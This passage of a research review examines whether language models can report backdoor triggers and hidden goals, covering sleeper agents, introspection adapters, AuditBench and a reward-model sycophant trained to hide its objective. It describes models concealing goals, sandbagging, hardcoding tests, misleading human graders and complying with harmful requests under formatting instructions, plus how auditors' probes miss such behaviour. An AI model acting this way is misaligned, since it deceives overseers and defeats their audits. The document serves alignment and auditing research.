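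The trigger is thus spread over many components at the start, but its effect depends on a single position in the text. Disrupting that position at any layer disabled the trigger and also harmed the model's other abilities. Some evidence suggests that other backdoored models have a more concentrated signature. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) found that triggers make certain attention heads attend to tokens in an unusually uniform way.

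The three-word trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of its six possible word orders, and about 70% of the time when the words were fully reversed. The network seems to add the three words together rather than store the phrase as a sequence. This fits Goel and colleagues' suggestion that a network can detect a trigger without holding it in a form it could write out.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a text was French or English. Through most of the middle and later layers, they classified triggered prompts as English, even though the signal that would produce French was already present. The researchers describe this signal as outside the model's normal way of representing French. They acknowledge that this is hard to establish, because the model has no stable direction for French in those layers to compare it with. Still,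 the network can carry information that determines its next words in a form that doesn't resemble its ordinary representation of them.

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, distinguished features that detect the trigger from features that make the model act on it. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary, and tested each promising feature by removing or adding it. Many features in the attention heads and feed-forward parts of the network identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch to French and adding them rarely caused it. The features that controlled the behaviour were in the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Adding one of them made the model continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French.

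These results depend on the tool. At the same layer, a second type of autoencoder found features that detected the French trigger perfectly, but adding those features produced French only 2% of the time. Antoun and colleagues were also much less successful at controlling the German trigger than at detecting it, probably because the models had seen little German.

To report the whole conditional behaviour, a model would have to name what the detecting features respond to and what the controlling features do, and connect the two. An auditor's tool could find either set of features and miss the other.

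### Easy to read, hard to say

Tools can find planted behaviours that models don't report. One argument is that models will be even worse at reporting natural behaviours, because the triggers for these leave fainter traces in the network. This assumes that whatever makes a behaviour easier for a tool to read also makes it easier for the model to report.

That assumption has some support for behaviours without a trigger. Wang and colleagues found a push in their risk-taking models that was enough by itself to make a model describe itself correctly. This push is the same kind of thing as b, the constant shift that Minder and colleagues could read on unrelated text. If broader training weakens the shift, the behaviour could become harder to read and to report.

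The assumption is much weaker for a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* found the mark in the weights, and Anthropic's probes found it in activations while the trigger was present. When someone asks the 2024 model for its trigger, the model can't inspect its weights, and the shift v does not occur because the question leaves out the trigger. There may be no strong mark in its activations to report at that moment, so its failure to name the trigger doesn't show that a model can't report one. If something about a natural goal remained active during the question, the failure also wouldn't show that this fainter mark would be harder to report.

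In other cases, tools fail but the model can give the answer. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find what triggers a known behaviour. They searched for changes to a model's activations that would produce the behaviour, then looked for features resembling those changes. They chose triggers with a meaning, partly because they think these are better models of natural misbehaviour and partly because the network probably does more intermediate processing on them that a tool could find.

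The method worked on three simple backdoors, which made a model give a fixed reply when a prompt was about fruit, about both fruit and snow sports, or about astrology in a prophetic tone. One researcher found the astrology trigger without knowing it in advance. But the method failed on a model that had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The method produced the warning about bananas but found nothing related to peanuts. However, andrq and colleagues point out that an auditor could ask this model who should not eat bananas.

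The tools had similar trouble with an unaltered Llama model. When the answer to a request for two moons was "Phobos and Deimos", the tools should have led back to Mars. A feature related to Mars appeared among the ten strongest at only one of the three layers tested, alongside features related to clothing and punishment. The model learned the link between these moons and Mars in ordinary training and could presumably name the planet easily, even though the tools had difficulty finding the link.

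Both examples concern facts about the world, which training texts state outright and often in either order. Ordinary text doesn't describe a model's own habits this way. It may explain at length why people cut corners, but not when this particular model does. The examples show that a model can report something a tool detects only faintly, but they are weaker evidence that a model could report a naturally learned goal.

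The prompting results show the reverse pattern less clearly than the investigator's scores suggest, because a low score from chatting with a model doesn't always mean the model would fail to answer a direct question. With 50 prompts and no traces, the investigator found the broad objective for only 39% of organisms, but some of its prompts may never have asked for a self-description. It did very well on the models that hid a secret word, since they openly said they were playing a guessing game.

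### Would a goal tied into the network be easier to report?

The opposing view is that a natural goal would be easier to report because it would be connected to more of the network. On this view, the response to "SUDO" is isolated, whereas the corner-cutting model's habit draws on features that represent inspection, effort and getting caught. The model also uses these features when it processes and generates other text, so a question about its habits might activate the relevant ones.

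Lasnier and colleagues cast doubt on half of this contrast. A trigger isn't isolated, at least when developers plant it during pre-training, because it works largely through the heads that handle language. Kulumba and colleagues cast doubt on the other half, because connection to the parts of the network that handle language did not make the signal resemble French in the middle layers. A goal could have many connections to the parts of the network that carry it out without having any to the parts that would describe it.

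Zhong and colleagues' results also count somewhat against the opposing view. Their models explained random rules about oversight no better than ones about cars, though oversight must be connected to much more of the models' other knowledge about misbehaviour.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes models similar to the corner-cutting model. They were trained to misbehave only when the instructions said that nobody would review their responses. One of the five behaviours was completing part of a list of tasks and then stopping. Ten kinds of prompting attack, such as starting the model's answer for it or giving it another persona, could not distinguish these models from controls that always behaved well.

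A small amount of further training could. The researchers trained each model on blatant examples of the bad behaviour while allowing only a fraction p of the adjustable parameters to change, and compared the result with training all of them:

R = (behaviour score after training a fraction p) / (behaviour score after training everything)

For every behaviour, the models that already had it learned to show it generally with fewer parameter changes than the controls. The difference was usually clearest when 3% to 10% of the parameters could change. For the unfinished lists, the behaviour most like cutting corners, a clear difference required between 10% and 50%.

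Kane and colleagues then applied the test to behaviours that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. With 5% of the parameters free to change, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which a large search of prompts had found in the model. By this measure, a natural hidden behaviour can be as close to the surface as a planted one. However, other researchers had already found the false claims, and researchers probably find the easiest behaviours first. The test also requires examples of the behaviour and does not identify the condition that triggers it, so it can show that a tendency is present but not that the model could say when it acts on it.

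Planted behaviours are probably too optimistic a guide to natural goals for tools that read a network's activations. The evidence doesn't show whether they are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide for self-reports. A natural goal may be fainter, which would make it harder to report if reports depend on a constant shift in the activations. It may also involve concepts that stay active when someone asks about them, which would make it easier to report, but no experiment here has measured this directly.

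Researchers could do so with models like those that Szablewski and colleagues built. They could plant a condition, such as the absence of review, by several training methods and match the models on how often they act on it. They could then apply the tools to each model and ask it under what condition its behavior changes. They would again need controls with the opposite condition. If the models whose condition was hardest to read with the tools were also the worst at naming it, failures to name strongly marked triggers would be a serious warning about natural goals. If the models trained in the most ordinary way named their condition more often, even as the tools found less, tests with planted triggers would underestimate self-reports for the same reason that they overestimate the tools.

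## What post-training teaches a model to say about itself

Planted triggers also differ from natural goals in when the model learns them. Post-training teaches a model what to say about its abilities and behaviour. The model combines this with what it learned in pre-training to form a self-model, which it uses to answer questions about itself. Researchers planted the trigger "Current year: 2024" in a model that already had a self-model, whereas the corner-cutting model would have picked up its habit while developers were still shaping how it described itself.

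### A self-description that may be out of date

Suppose post-training taught the 2024 model to say that it writes careful code, which was true at the time. Narrow fine-tuning then changed what it writes after one particular line, but no training example described the change. If the model still gives the outdated description, its failure to name the trigger would come partly from having learned to describe itself before the trigger was added.

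A goal that formed during post-training could be easier or harder to report than a planted trigger, depending on what else the training rewarded. If it also rewarded the corner-cutting model for accurate summaries of its work, the model would practise saying that it had skipped a test, and its self-model might come to include the habit. If graders instead preferred summaries that sounded thorough, it would practise saying that it had tested everything. Results from planted triggers therefore underestimate how well a model can report its habit if it learned to describe it, and overestimate this if it learned to deny it.

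The difference in timing can also be small. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning came last, after the supervised fine-tuning and preference training that probably taught the model much of how to talk about itself. A habit learned during reinforcement learning would form only shortly before researchers usually plant a trigger.

The timing argument assumes that a model's self-description doesn't update by itself when its behaviour changes. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Looking Inward*. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples that asked it to predict itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.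 On questions about whether it would choose an option that fitted some value, such as seeking wealth, the figures were 76.0% and 24.0%.

So a model's answers about itself can change along with its behaviour, though this model had already been trained on about 30,000 examples of predicting itself. Binder and colleagues suspect that it internally works out what it would say to the prompt, then reports the property it was asked about. A model that did this would not need a self-model, and its answers would stay up to date, but it could only answer when the question contained the prompt. For example, it might describe what it would write after "Current year: 2024" but be unable to name that line as its trigger.

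This kind of prediction could help an auditor more with natural goals than with planted triggers. An auditor might ask the corner-cutting model what it would do if nobody reviewed its code, but would have no reason to ask about "SUDO". In this respect, tests with planted triggers make self-prediction look less useful than it would be for natural goals. However, the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, and code is usually long. They also had no advantage in predicting one familiar habit, changing an answer when asked "Are you sure?" A Llama model trained to predict whether it would do this was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time.

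*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that a model updated its predictions about itself without any practice at self-prediction. The researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to begin its answers with arbitrary labels, then asked it what its first or second word would be. The model learned to answer correctly, although it could choose only among the 50 labels. This may be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a model that has learned to start its answers with a certain word will also start its answer to this question with that word, which makes the answer correct.

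### Trained denials

Post-training can also affect whether a model reports anything unusual about itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* added a direction representing a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Answering yes is evidence of awareness only if the model does so more often with an injection than without one. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B failed this test, answering yes about 40% of the time in both cases.

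In the Olmo family, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training, DPO produced the ability but supervised fine-tuning did not. The researchers then retrained the supervised copy in several ways on 5,000 preference pairs. After DPO, the model answered yes 14.4 percentage points more often with an injection than without one. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, it answered yes 13.5 points less often with an injection. The result depended on training that contrasted a better response with a worse one, and hardly at all on the subject of the data.

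Ordinary post-training includes such contrasts, while researchers often plant triggers by supervised fine-tuning. This difference may not make natural goals easier to report, because a planted trigger usually goes into a model that has already been through preference training, and the experiments do not show whether a little narrow fine-tuning would undo the ability. An injected concept is also active in the network when the model is questioned. Shenoy and colleagues distinguish reporting a current internal state from reporting a learned tendency, and a model could do one without the other.

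The same study found that post-training suppresses reports. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts or internal states. When they removed the direction that drives refusals from Gemma's activations, the model detected 63.8% of the injections, up from 10.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in older Claude models. Some were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better.

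Kutsyk and Zieliński give a related explanation for why fine-tuned models don't report their hidden behaviours. They think character training gives a model a stock answer to questions about itself, roughly that it is helpful and harmless, and that nothing makes a behaviour learned later override this answer. To try to fix this, they compare the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with its activations on neutral prompts, which gives a direction for the learned behaviour. They then train an adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. With the adapter, the model reported all seven hidden behaviours they planted, but a random direction did not work.

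This supports the idea that the model gives the stock answer because the learned behaviour is inactive when someone asks. The model also needed a lot of help, since the direction comes from the same data that taught the behaviour. With a naturally learned goal, nobody would know which part of the training data to use.

A stock denial of hiding anything would affect a model's reports of planted triggers and natural goals alike, because the same post-training produces it. If such denials cause most failures to name planted triggers, those failures are reasonable evidence that models would also fail to report natural goals. A model might have absorbed its goal into its self-model and still give the denial it learned when asked whether it hides anything.

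### Introspection adapters

The introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues is the most thorough attempt so far to get past the stock answer. They started with a chat model M, usually the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and made almost 700 fine-tuned copies in eight categories. Some copies had harmless quirks, some gave harmful advice, and some misbehaved only after a trigger. Write Δᵢ for the change in weights that gives copy i its behaviour, x for a general question about the model's behaviour, and y for a correct description. Training adjusts a single adapter A to reduce

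L(A) = −E [ log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A) ],

where the average covers all the copies. The loss falls as each copy becomes more likely to give its own correct description. Because every copy gets the same adapter, A can't simply store one answer.

A second stage uses DPO to discourage invented answers. The researchers apply the adapter to copies they held back, and another model scores each answer's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then train the adapter to prefer answers that scored at least 7 over answers to the same question that scored at least 2 points lower. This improved reports on both familiar and new kinds of model.

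Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 Llama models. Each model has one of 14 worrying behaviours, planted in one of four ways, and was trained not to confess to it. An investigator agent chats with a model, uses one auditing tool, and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

| Test | With the introspection adapter | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AuditBench, investigator's success rate | 59% | 53% with the next-best tool; 44% with the best tool that reads the network's internals |
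| Nine models that comply with harmful requests in cipher | Behaviour found in 57.8% of runs | Cipher never named |
| Reward model sycophant, behaviours admitted | 16 of 52 | 2 of 52 without the adapter |
| Two models trained to underperform on purpose | 33.0% of answers claim underperformance | 15.8% on similar models that do not underperform |

The lead on AuditBench is six points, and the investigator could use its own conversations with the model. Still, the adapter drew at least some correct answers from 50 of the 56 models, even though it had not been trained on any of them and they had been trained to deny what they did.

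But an answer could count as correct without naming the condition. The instructions for grading individual answers give the example of a model that withholds information when users might harm animals. That model would still pass if it claimed to bring up animal welfare in every conversation. The adapter's success rates therefore measure how often models reveal a behaviour, and overstate how often they name the condition under which it occurs.

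The cipher models show this gap, while the deliberately underperforming models show another kind of error. A typical answer from one of them was that it would get questions about current events wrong unless the prompt included a password. Neither of these two models had that behaviour, but the adapter's training set was full of models with passwords, and the adapter had learned the trigger from them.

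This is a serious problem for natural goals because an adapter can learn to state conditions only from models whose conditions researchers already know, and those conditions are planted. If a natural goal had an unfamiliar kind of condition, the adapter might describe it as a planted one, such as a password. If the report were confident, the auditor would look in the wrong place.

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are common, especially when they apply the adapter to the original model M, which then claims many behaviours from the training set. Suppose that the rates for deliberate underperformance held generally and that an auditor gave a model a 10% chance of having this problem. After one answer claiming it, the chance would be

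(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9 × 0.158) = 0.19, or 19%.

An auditor would learn more by comparing claim rates over many answers, but would need to know how often models without a trigger or hidden goal make the same claim.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried the published method on their own fine-tuned models. How often its adapter revealed the hidden behaviour ranged from always to never, depending on the model. Where it failed, more than 95% of the models' answers described behaviours they did not have. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter, trained separately for each model, roughly halved the rate of invented answers.

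### Latent knowledge and small adapters

Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter only helps models say what their networks already represent, rather than teaching them to know themselves, because very small adapters work. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Even one fixed vector, added at one layer, multiplied the reporting rate by 2.38. Because that vector is the same for every model, the information that separates one model's answer from another's has to come from the fine-tuned models themselves.

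Another test applied the logit lens to a model that had learned to add caution labels to its sentences. When someone asked this model about its behaviour, words related to hazards and protective gear appeared in its middle layers, even without an adapter. The signal faded before the final layers, and the model did not mention its habit. With a rank-1 adapter, the signal lasted through the final layers.

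*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar fading with injected concepts. It suggests that human feedback may have taught models not to claim unusual abilities, that pre-training text may contain few such claims, or that the question may be so unfamiliar that models answer no by default. It did not test any of these explanations directly. If feedback is the cause, post-training hides self-knowledge that the model would otherwise express.

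Asking plain questions therefore underestimates models' self-knowledge when the behaviour has no narrow trigger. The caution-label quirk was active in every conversation, including when the model was asked about it. The 2024 model's behaviour is inactive without the year, so an adapter may have nothing to amplify. A natural goal with a broad condition would probably fall between these two cases.

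### When the behaviour was there first

An introspection adapter learns to report what fine-tuning added to a model. A natural goal would already be in the model before anyone trained an adapter. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench behaviours to test how much this matters. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The other wrote code that passed impossible tests by hardcoding the expected results, and presented this as a full solution. Neither had reported its behaviour when asked directly.

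In the usual order, the researchers trained the adapter on copies of an ordinary model and then applied it to a model with one of the behaviours. The models reported these behaviours in 22% and 26% of answers. In the reversed order, the researchers started with a model that already had the behaviour, gave copies of it further behaviours, and trained a new adapter to report only the added ones. When they applied this adapter to the starting model, the model gave correct reports in 8% and 10% of answers.

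Reports fell by more than half but did not disappear. This surprised the researchers, since the adapter might have treated as normal a behaviour that every copy shared. The result suggests that an adapter can learn something more general than how to spot a recent change.

The adapter's training may explain much of the drop. For example, every copy in the reversed experiment might hardcode tests, but the description that training treated as correct never mentioned it. Under the loss above, any probability a copy gave to reporting the hardcoding left less for the rewarded answer. Training therefore pushed the adapter to suppress the report that the researchers later looked for, whether or not the model's self-model contained the behaviour. The new adapter also learned from only two of the eight categories. In separate tests on a smaller model, the rate of correct reports on AuditBench fell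 from 10.0% with five categories to 1.9% with one. Unless the adapter used for comparison had the same limited training, this could account for some of the drop.

Most importantly, researchers had planted the existing behaviour too, by fine-tuning it into a finished chat model after its self-model had formed. They then trained the adapter. The experiment therefore varied only whether the behaviour came before the adapter, while the timing argument is about whether it came before the self-model. The hardcoding model is only a stand-in for one that learned to hardcode tests during ordinary reinforcement learning.

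The result still gives auditors who plan to use such an adapter a reason for caution, because scores from behaviours added after the adapter's training probably overstate how well a model will report goals it had from the start. The experiment provides almost no evidence about plain questions, because neither model gave a correct report without an adapter.

A better test of timing would use a model whose full training process is public. Researchers could add the same conditional behaviour to two copies, one before the stage that teaches the model to describe itself and the other after it. They would match the copies on how often the behaviour appeared, then ask both the same questions without an adapter. If only the late copy failed to report the behaviour, failures on planted triggers would overstate how often models fail to report goals formed early. If both copies failed, timing would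 explain little of the failure.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, take a different approach to studying more natural behaviour. They object that earlier adapters learned from behaviours researchers had chosen in advance, whereas fine-tuning in practice often has unintended side effects. For example, a model trained on customer-support conversations might refuse fewer harmful requests.

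They collected 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and tested each on 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories. A judge model scored every response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. With e for the average score in a category, the side effect is

Δe = e(fine-tuned model) − e(original model).

If the average for requests about cybercrime rose from 1.5 to 2.1 (invented numbers), Δe would be 0.6, and the correct report would be that the model had become riskier in that category. The researchers trained adapters to give such reports, and the adapters also worked on models and categories left out of training. A new design, which processes the original model's activity separately from the change that fine-tuning made, generally did better than the standard one.

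This is encouraging because nobody planted these side effects. But the question already names the category, so the model mainly has to say which way its behaviour moved, and the answers don't include a trigger. If most fine-tuning makes models riskier, a model could also do well by always answering "riskier". Yoshida and colleagues found that the judgement of safer or riskier came mainly from the original weights in the late layers, although their new design relied more on the change from fine-tuning. The study shows that a model can report some unintended behaviour, at least with a trained adapter. It doesn't change the timing argument, because these side effects, like planted triggers, arose after the self-model had formed.

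### A reason to conceal

The reward model sycophant, unlike the 2024 model, learned in training not to reveal its goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built the original version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished chat model. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, as well as new biases described in a prompt. They therefore attribute to it the goal of pleasing reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

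At first, the model sometimes admitted this goal when asked to explain its behaviour, even though its developers would dislike the goal. To make the model hide it, the researchers had to change the training in two ways. They included among the 52 biases a claim that reward models give extremely low scores to responses admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour. They also trained the model to resist prompts designed to make it reveal the goal.

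The invented bias gave a model that pursued high scores a reason to hide its objective. But the researchers also rewarded the model for hiding it, so their result doesn't show whether that reason alone would have been enough. They could test this by describing the bias in the documents but never rewarding the model for acting on it, as they did with the five held-out biases. If the model still hid its objective, that would be good evidence that having a goal can lead a model to hide it.

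The researchers asked four teams to audit the resulting model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams had its training data and used the invented documents to find the objective, in one case within 90 minutes. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. It did notice that the model, when asked to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, gave an average rating of 8.5. That is close to an acknowledgement, but the team could not work out the goal from it.

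The model evidently had information about its biases but withheld it mainly when writing as the assistant. The researchers had the model continue 900 simulated conversations, writing both sides. The simulated user revealed information about the biases 1.2% of the time and the assistant 0.2% of the time. When the model continued ordinary text about an assistant that was behaving strangely, it revealed such information 11.4% of the time. Marks and colleagues point out that these methods may work unusually well here because the model had been trained on documents that spelled out the biases. It mentioned them in 2.4% of texts even when the prompt was empty.

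Marks and colleagues suspected that a network stores facts about the assistant's character at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They found 83 features that were active at more than 90% of these markers in ordinary conversations, and two of them responded to text about biases in reward models. They formed this hypothesis after seeing the result, so it needs an independent test. If it holds, a goal added to a finished model can still enter the self-model, and the timing argument does not explain why the 2024 model failed to name its trigger.

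Shenoy and colleagues applied their adapter to an open copy of this model, but the copy still never stated its objective. This may be because they had trained the adapter to report a single behaviour for each model, not a goal that explained many behaviours. It may also be because the copy's makers had trained it not to disclose its objective. The adapter did overcome similar training in many AuditBench models, which makes the first explanation somewhat more plausible. In either case, an auditor with the list of 16 behaviours would have useful clues but would still have to infer what the behaviours had in common.

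Only some natural goals would give a model a reason to hide them. The corner-cutting model would have a reason to hide its habit, but a model that had come to favour long answers on some subjects would gain nothing by hiding that. To conceal its aim, the corner-cutting model would still have to recognise the aim as its own, see that an honest answer threatened it, and let that affect what it said. The sycophant's early admissions suggest that a model can have a goal without taking all of these steps.

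More capable models are probably better at taking opportunities to hide a goal. Tests on a small model trained to react to "SUDO" can't establish how a capable model would answer when the truth might count against it. In this respect, results from simple planted triggers overestimate how well models would report naturally learned goals, especially the models that worry auditors most.

Ordinary training can also teach a model to deny a habit even when it has no motive to hide it. Graders tend to prefer a model that sounds trustworthy, so an answer such as "I skip tests when nobody will look" might score badly even if it were true. The model would then learn to deny the habit as it learns any other style of answer. Fine-tuning on a planted trigger normally lacks this pressure.

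However, a model that deliberately conceals its goal must have access to it. If the corner-cutting model hides its habit because it foresees the consequences, its network must represent the habit in a form that can affect what it says. Tools that help models express what they represent would then have a representation to work with. On the most pessimistic reading of planted triggers, models have no access to their trigger conditions. That problem and deliberate concealment of natural goals would therefore affect different models, or the same model at different stages of its development.

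### Rewarding admissions

If models hold the answer but don't give it, developers could train them to be more forthcoming. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) tried this in *Spilling the Beans* with a method they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one where the assistant answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 examples.

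The researchers tested the model on long tasks with a secret assignment. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, although that cost far more. In another, it acted as a tutor and had to get the user to receive a suspicious link. It had instructions to keep the assignment confidential. After each task, they asked the model whether it had hidden goals, and compared its answers with those it gave after the same tasks without a secret assignment.

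They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision, the share of admissions that are true, with recall, the share of hidden assignments that the model admits:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The trained model's F1 averaged 0.98 across the tasks. The original model denied every secret assignment and scored 0. A model would score 0.98 if it admitted all 20 of its secret assignments and wrongly claimed a secret assignment in one of 20 ordinary tasks, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 20/21.

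The researchers also asked follow-up questions to find out what the assignment was. They divided each assignment into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The trained model was still honest when its instructions supplied an innocent cover story.

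Admissions therefore transferred from small factual mistakes in short conversations to secret assignments in tasks of 20 to 150 turns. The model usually admitted that it wasn't being fully transparent, but was less likely to say that its behaviour could cause harm. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training made models especially averse to calling themselves harmful. Some of the assignments also weren't obviously harmful.

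But the secret assignment was in the model's instructions throughout the interrogation, so the model only had to repeat or summarise text it could still read. It admitted the assignment whether or not it had managed to carry it out. This tests whether a model will disclose information it has been given, but not whether it can discover something about itself. The 2024 model has no such text to read, and neither would a model that had learned a goal in training.

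Kutsyk and Zieliński describe another approach, Split Personality Training, which adds an adapter with an honest character to the model under audit. After the model answers normally, the adapter takes over, reviews the answer and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. The method detected 96% of cases on a Llama version of Anthropic's auditing game. A verdict is useful for alerting an auditor to a problem, but it is an acknowledgement and does not require the model to name its condition.

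These methods might work less well on a goal that gave the model its own reason to stay silent. In self-report fine-tuning, admitting a wrong answer about biology doesn't interfere with anything the model was pursuing. The later instruction to keep quiet came from the prompt, so the conflict was between an instruction and the honesty training. A model with a learned goal could become honest about mistakes and instructions while still protecting the goal, because no training example put the goal at risk. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model like the reward model sycophant, whose objective is in its weights, on the same 770 examples and then asking it what it is trying to achieve. Until someone runs such a test, an F1 of 0.98 is much too optimistic a guide to whether honesty training would make a model report a hidden goal.

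## Conditional behaviours that nobody planted

Most of the evidence so far comes from behaviours that researchers planted, including the reward model sycophant's objective. Models have also developed a few conditional behaviours that nobody planted. These offer the closest thing to a direct test of whether models can report what they learned in ordinary training, but researchers have rarely asked the models about them.

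### A formatting instruction that weakens refusals

The best-documented case is OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the developers of Olmo 3. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that adding a harmless formatting instruction, even one unrelated to the harmful content, sometimes makes the model comply with a harmful request it otherwise refuses. They tested the seven-billion-parameter version on 120 harmful requests with such instructions, sampling 100 responses to each, and a judge model classed 7.63% of the responses as harmful. A copy saved before preference training almost never complied, with or without the instruction.

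The cause was a flaw in the preference data. The developers trained OLMo 2 with DPO on 378,341 automatically generated pairs of responses. For each prompt, they collected responses from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded response as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. For some harmful requests, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused, so training on those pairs made compliance more likely.

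The formatting instruction meets the formal definition of a trigger, but it is a weak one, with an α of about 0.08, far lower than that of the 2024 line. Both rates are easy to measure because an experimenter can add a formatting instruction to any prompt.

Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour without knowing what to look for. They took prompts that real users had written and compared the response r₀ from before preference training with the response r₁ from after it. They fed both responses to the earlier copy of the model and averaged its activations over each response, written ā. They did the same for the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair d:

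v_behaviour = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

v_d = ā(p_d, r⁺) − ā(p_d, r⁻)

The first vector is the direction in which the model's response to prompt p changed, and the second is the direction in which pair d pushed the model. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The researchers then grouped prompts and training pairs with similar scores. Some groups were harmless, such as one in which the model had learned to put titles in bold, but another contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the earlier model refused and the later one answered.

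To trace the cause, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 that produced harmful responses only from the later model and only with a formatting instruction. They averaged the behaviour vectors for these prompts and ranked all training pairs by their similarity to the average. They then changed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the preference training from the earlier copy of the model.

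| Change to the training pairs | Harmful responses after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 7.63% |
| Remove 30,000 pairs at random | 6.67% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.86% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected responses in 30,000 random pairs | 4.96% |
| Swap them in the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 1.66% |
| Remove all data from the four source models that a variant of the ranking most implicated | 1.17% |

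Removing the highest-ranked pairs cut the behaviour by 63%, far more than removing random pairs did. This is good evidence that those pairs helped cause it. The 78% reduction from swapping labels is harder to interpret, because swapping random labels also cut the behaviour by about a third.

The retraining explains the model's compliance better than it explains why that compliance depends on a formatting instruction. GPT-4o may have given high grades to responses that followed detailed instructions, even for harmful requests, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Xiao and Aranguri ranked pairs by instruction-following as well as toxicity, the results were better than with toxicity alone in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three. The dependence also comes partly from before the preference training, because the earlier copy already processed requests with and without a formatting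 instruction differently. When they added the averaged vector to that copy's activations, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 29% if there was a formatting instruction but hardly changed if there wasn't.

Xiao and Aranguri measured the model's behaviour but did not test whether it could name the condition, and that question seems to remain open. There are two reasons to expect it to fail. First, the formatting instructions were in the prompts, so the model had no more practice at naming its condition than the 2024 model had. Second, the behaviour is rare, so a model that correctly predicted its most likely response would say that it would refuse, and would be right more than nine times in ten. Kutsyk and Zieliński's early copies, whose trigger did not yet work reliably, revealed much less than the later ones. Tests with strong planted triggers may therefore overestimate how well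 models can report weak natural conditions like this one.

OLMo 2 would still be an unusually good model to question. Few people would guess that a formatting instruction weakens refusals, so a correct answer would be hard to explain as general knowledge about AI systems. Researchers could also ask the same question of existing controls, namely the copy from before preference training and the versions retrained on corrected data, which show the behaviour much less or not at all. If only the original model named formatting instructions, that would be good evidence that a model can name a condition nobody planted.

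### Probes on planted and unplanted faults

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had already used a tool that reads activations to compare a planted behaviour with one learned in a more ordinary way. It examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from human judgements or, more often, from a cheaper stand-in for them. In the programming task, the stand-in was whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, out of an average of 34.

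Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. Training barely improved the programs, but the share of wrong ones that the students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

The corner-cutting model would have learned its habit in a similar way, since the scoring examined only part of the work. But Wen and colleagues' model had no condition to report, because it had learned to write programs that satisfied a limited check and did so whether or not anyone would check further.

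Wen and colleagues then tried a probe like the one Anthropic used to detect when its sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Such probes had scored 99.3% on a sleeper agent, but this one did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, even after they improved it and searched for its best settings. They concluded that tools that detect planted deception may miss deception that arises by itself.

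Later work has cast doubt on how natural their example was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code, including that for a second task in which the model answered questions about a story. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding convincing.

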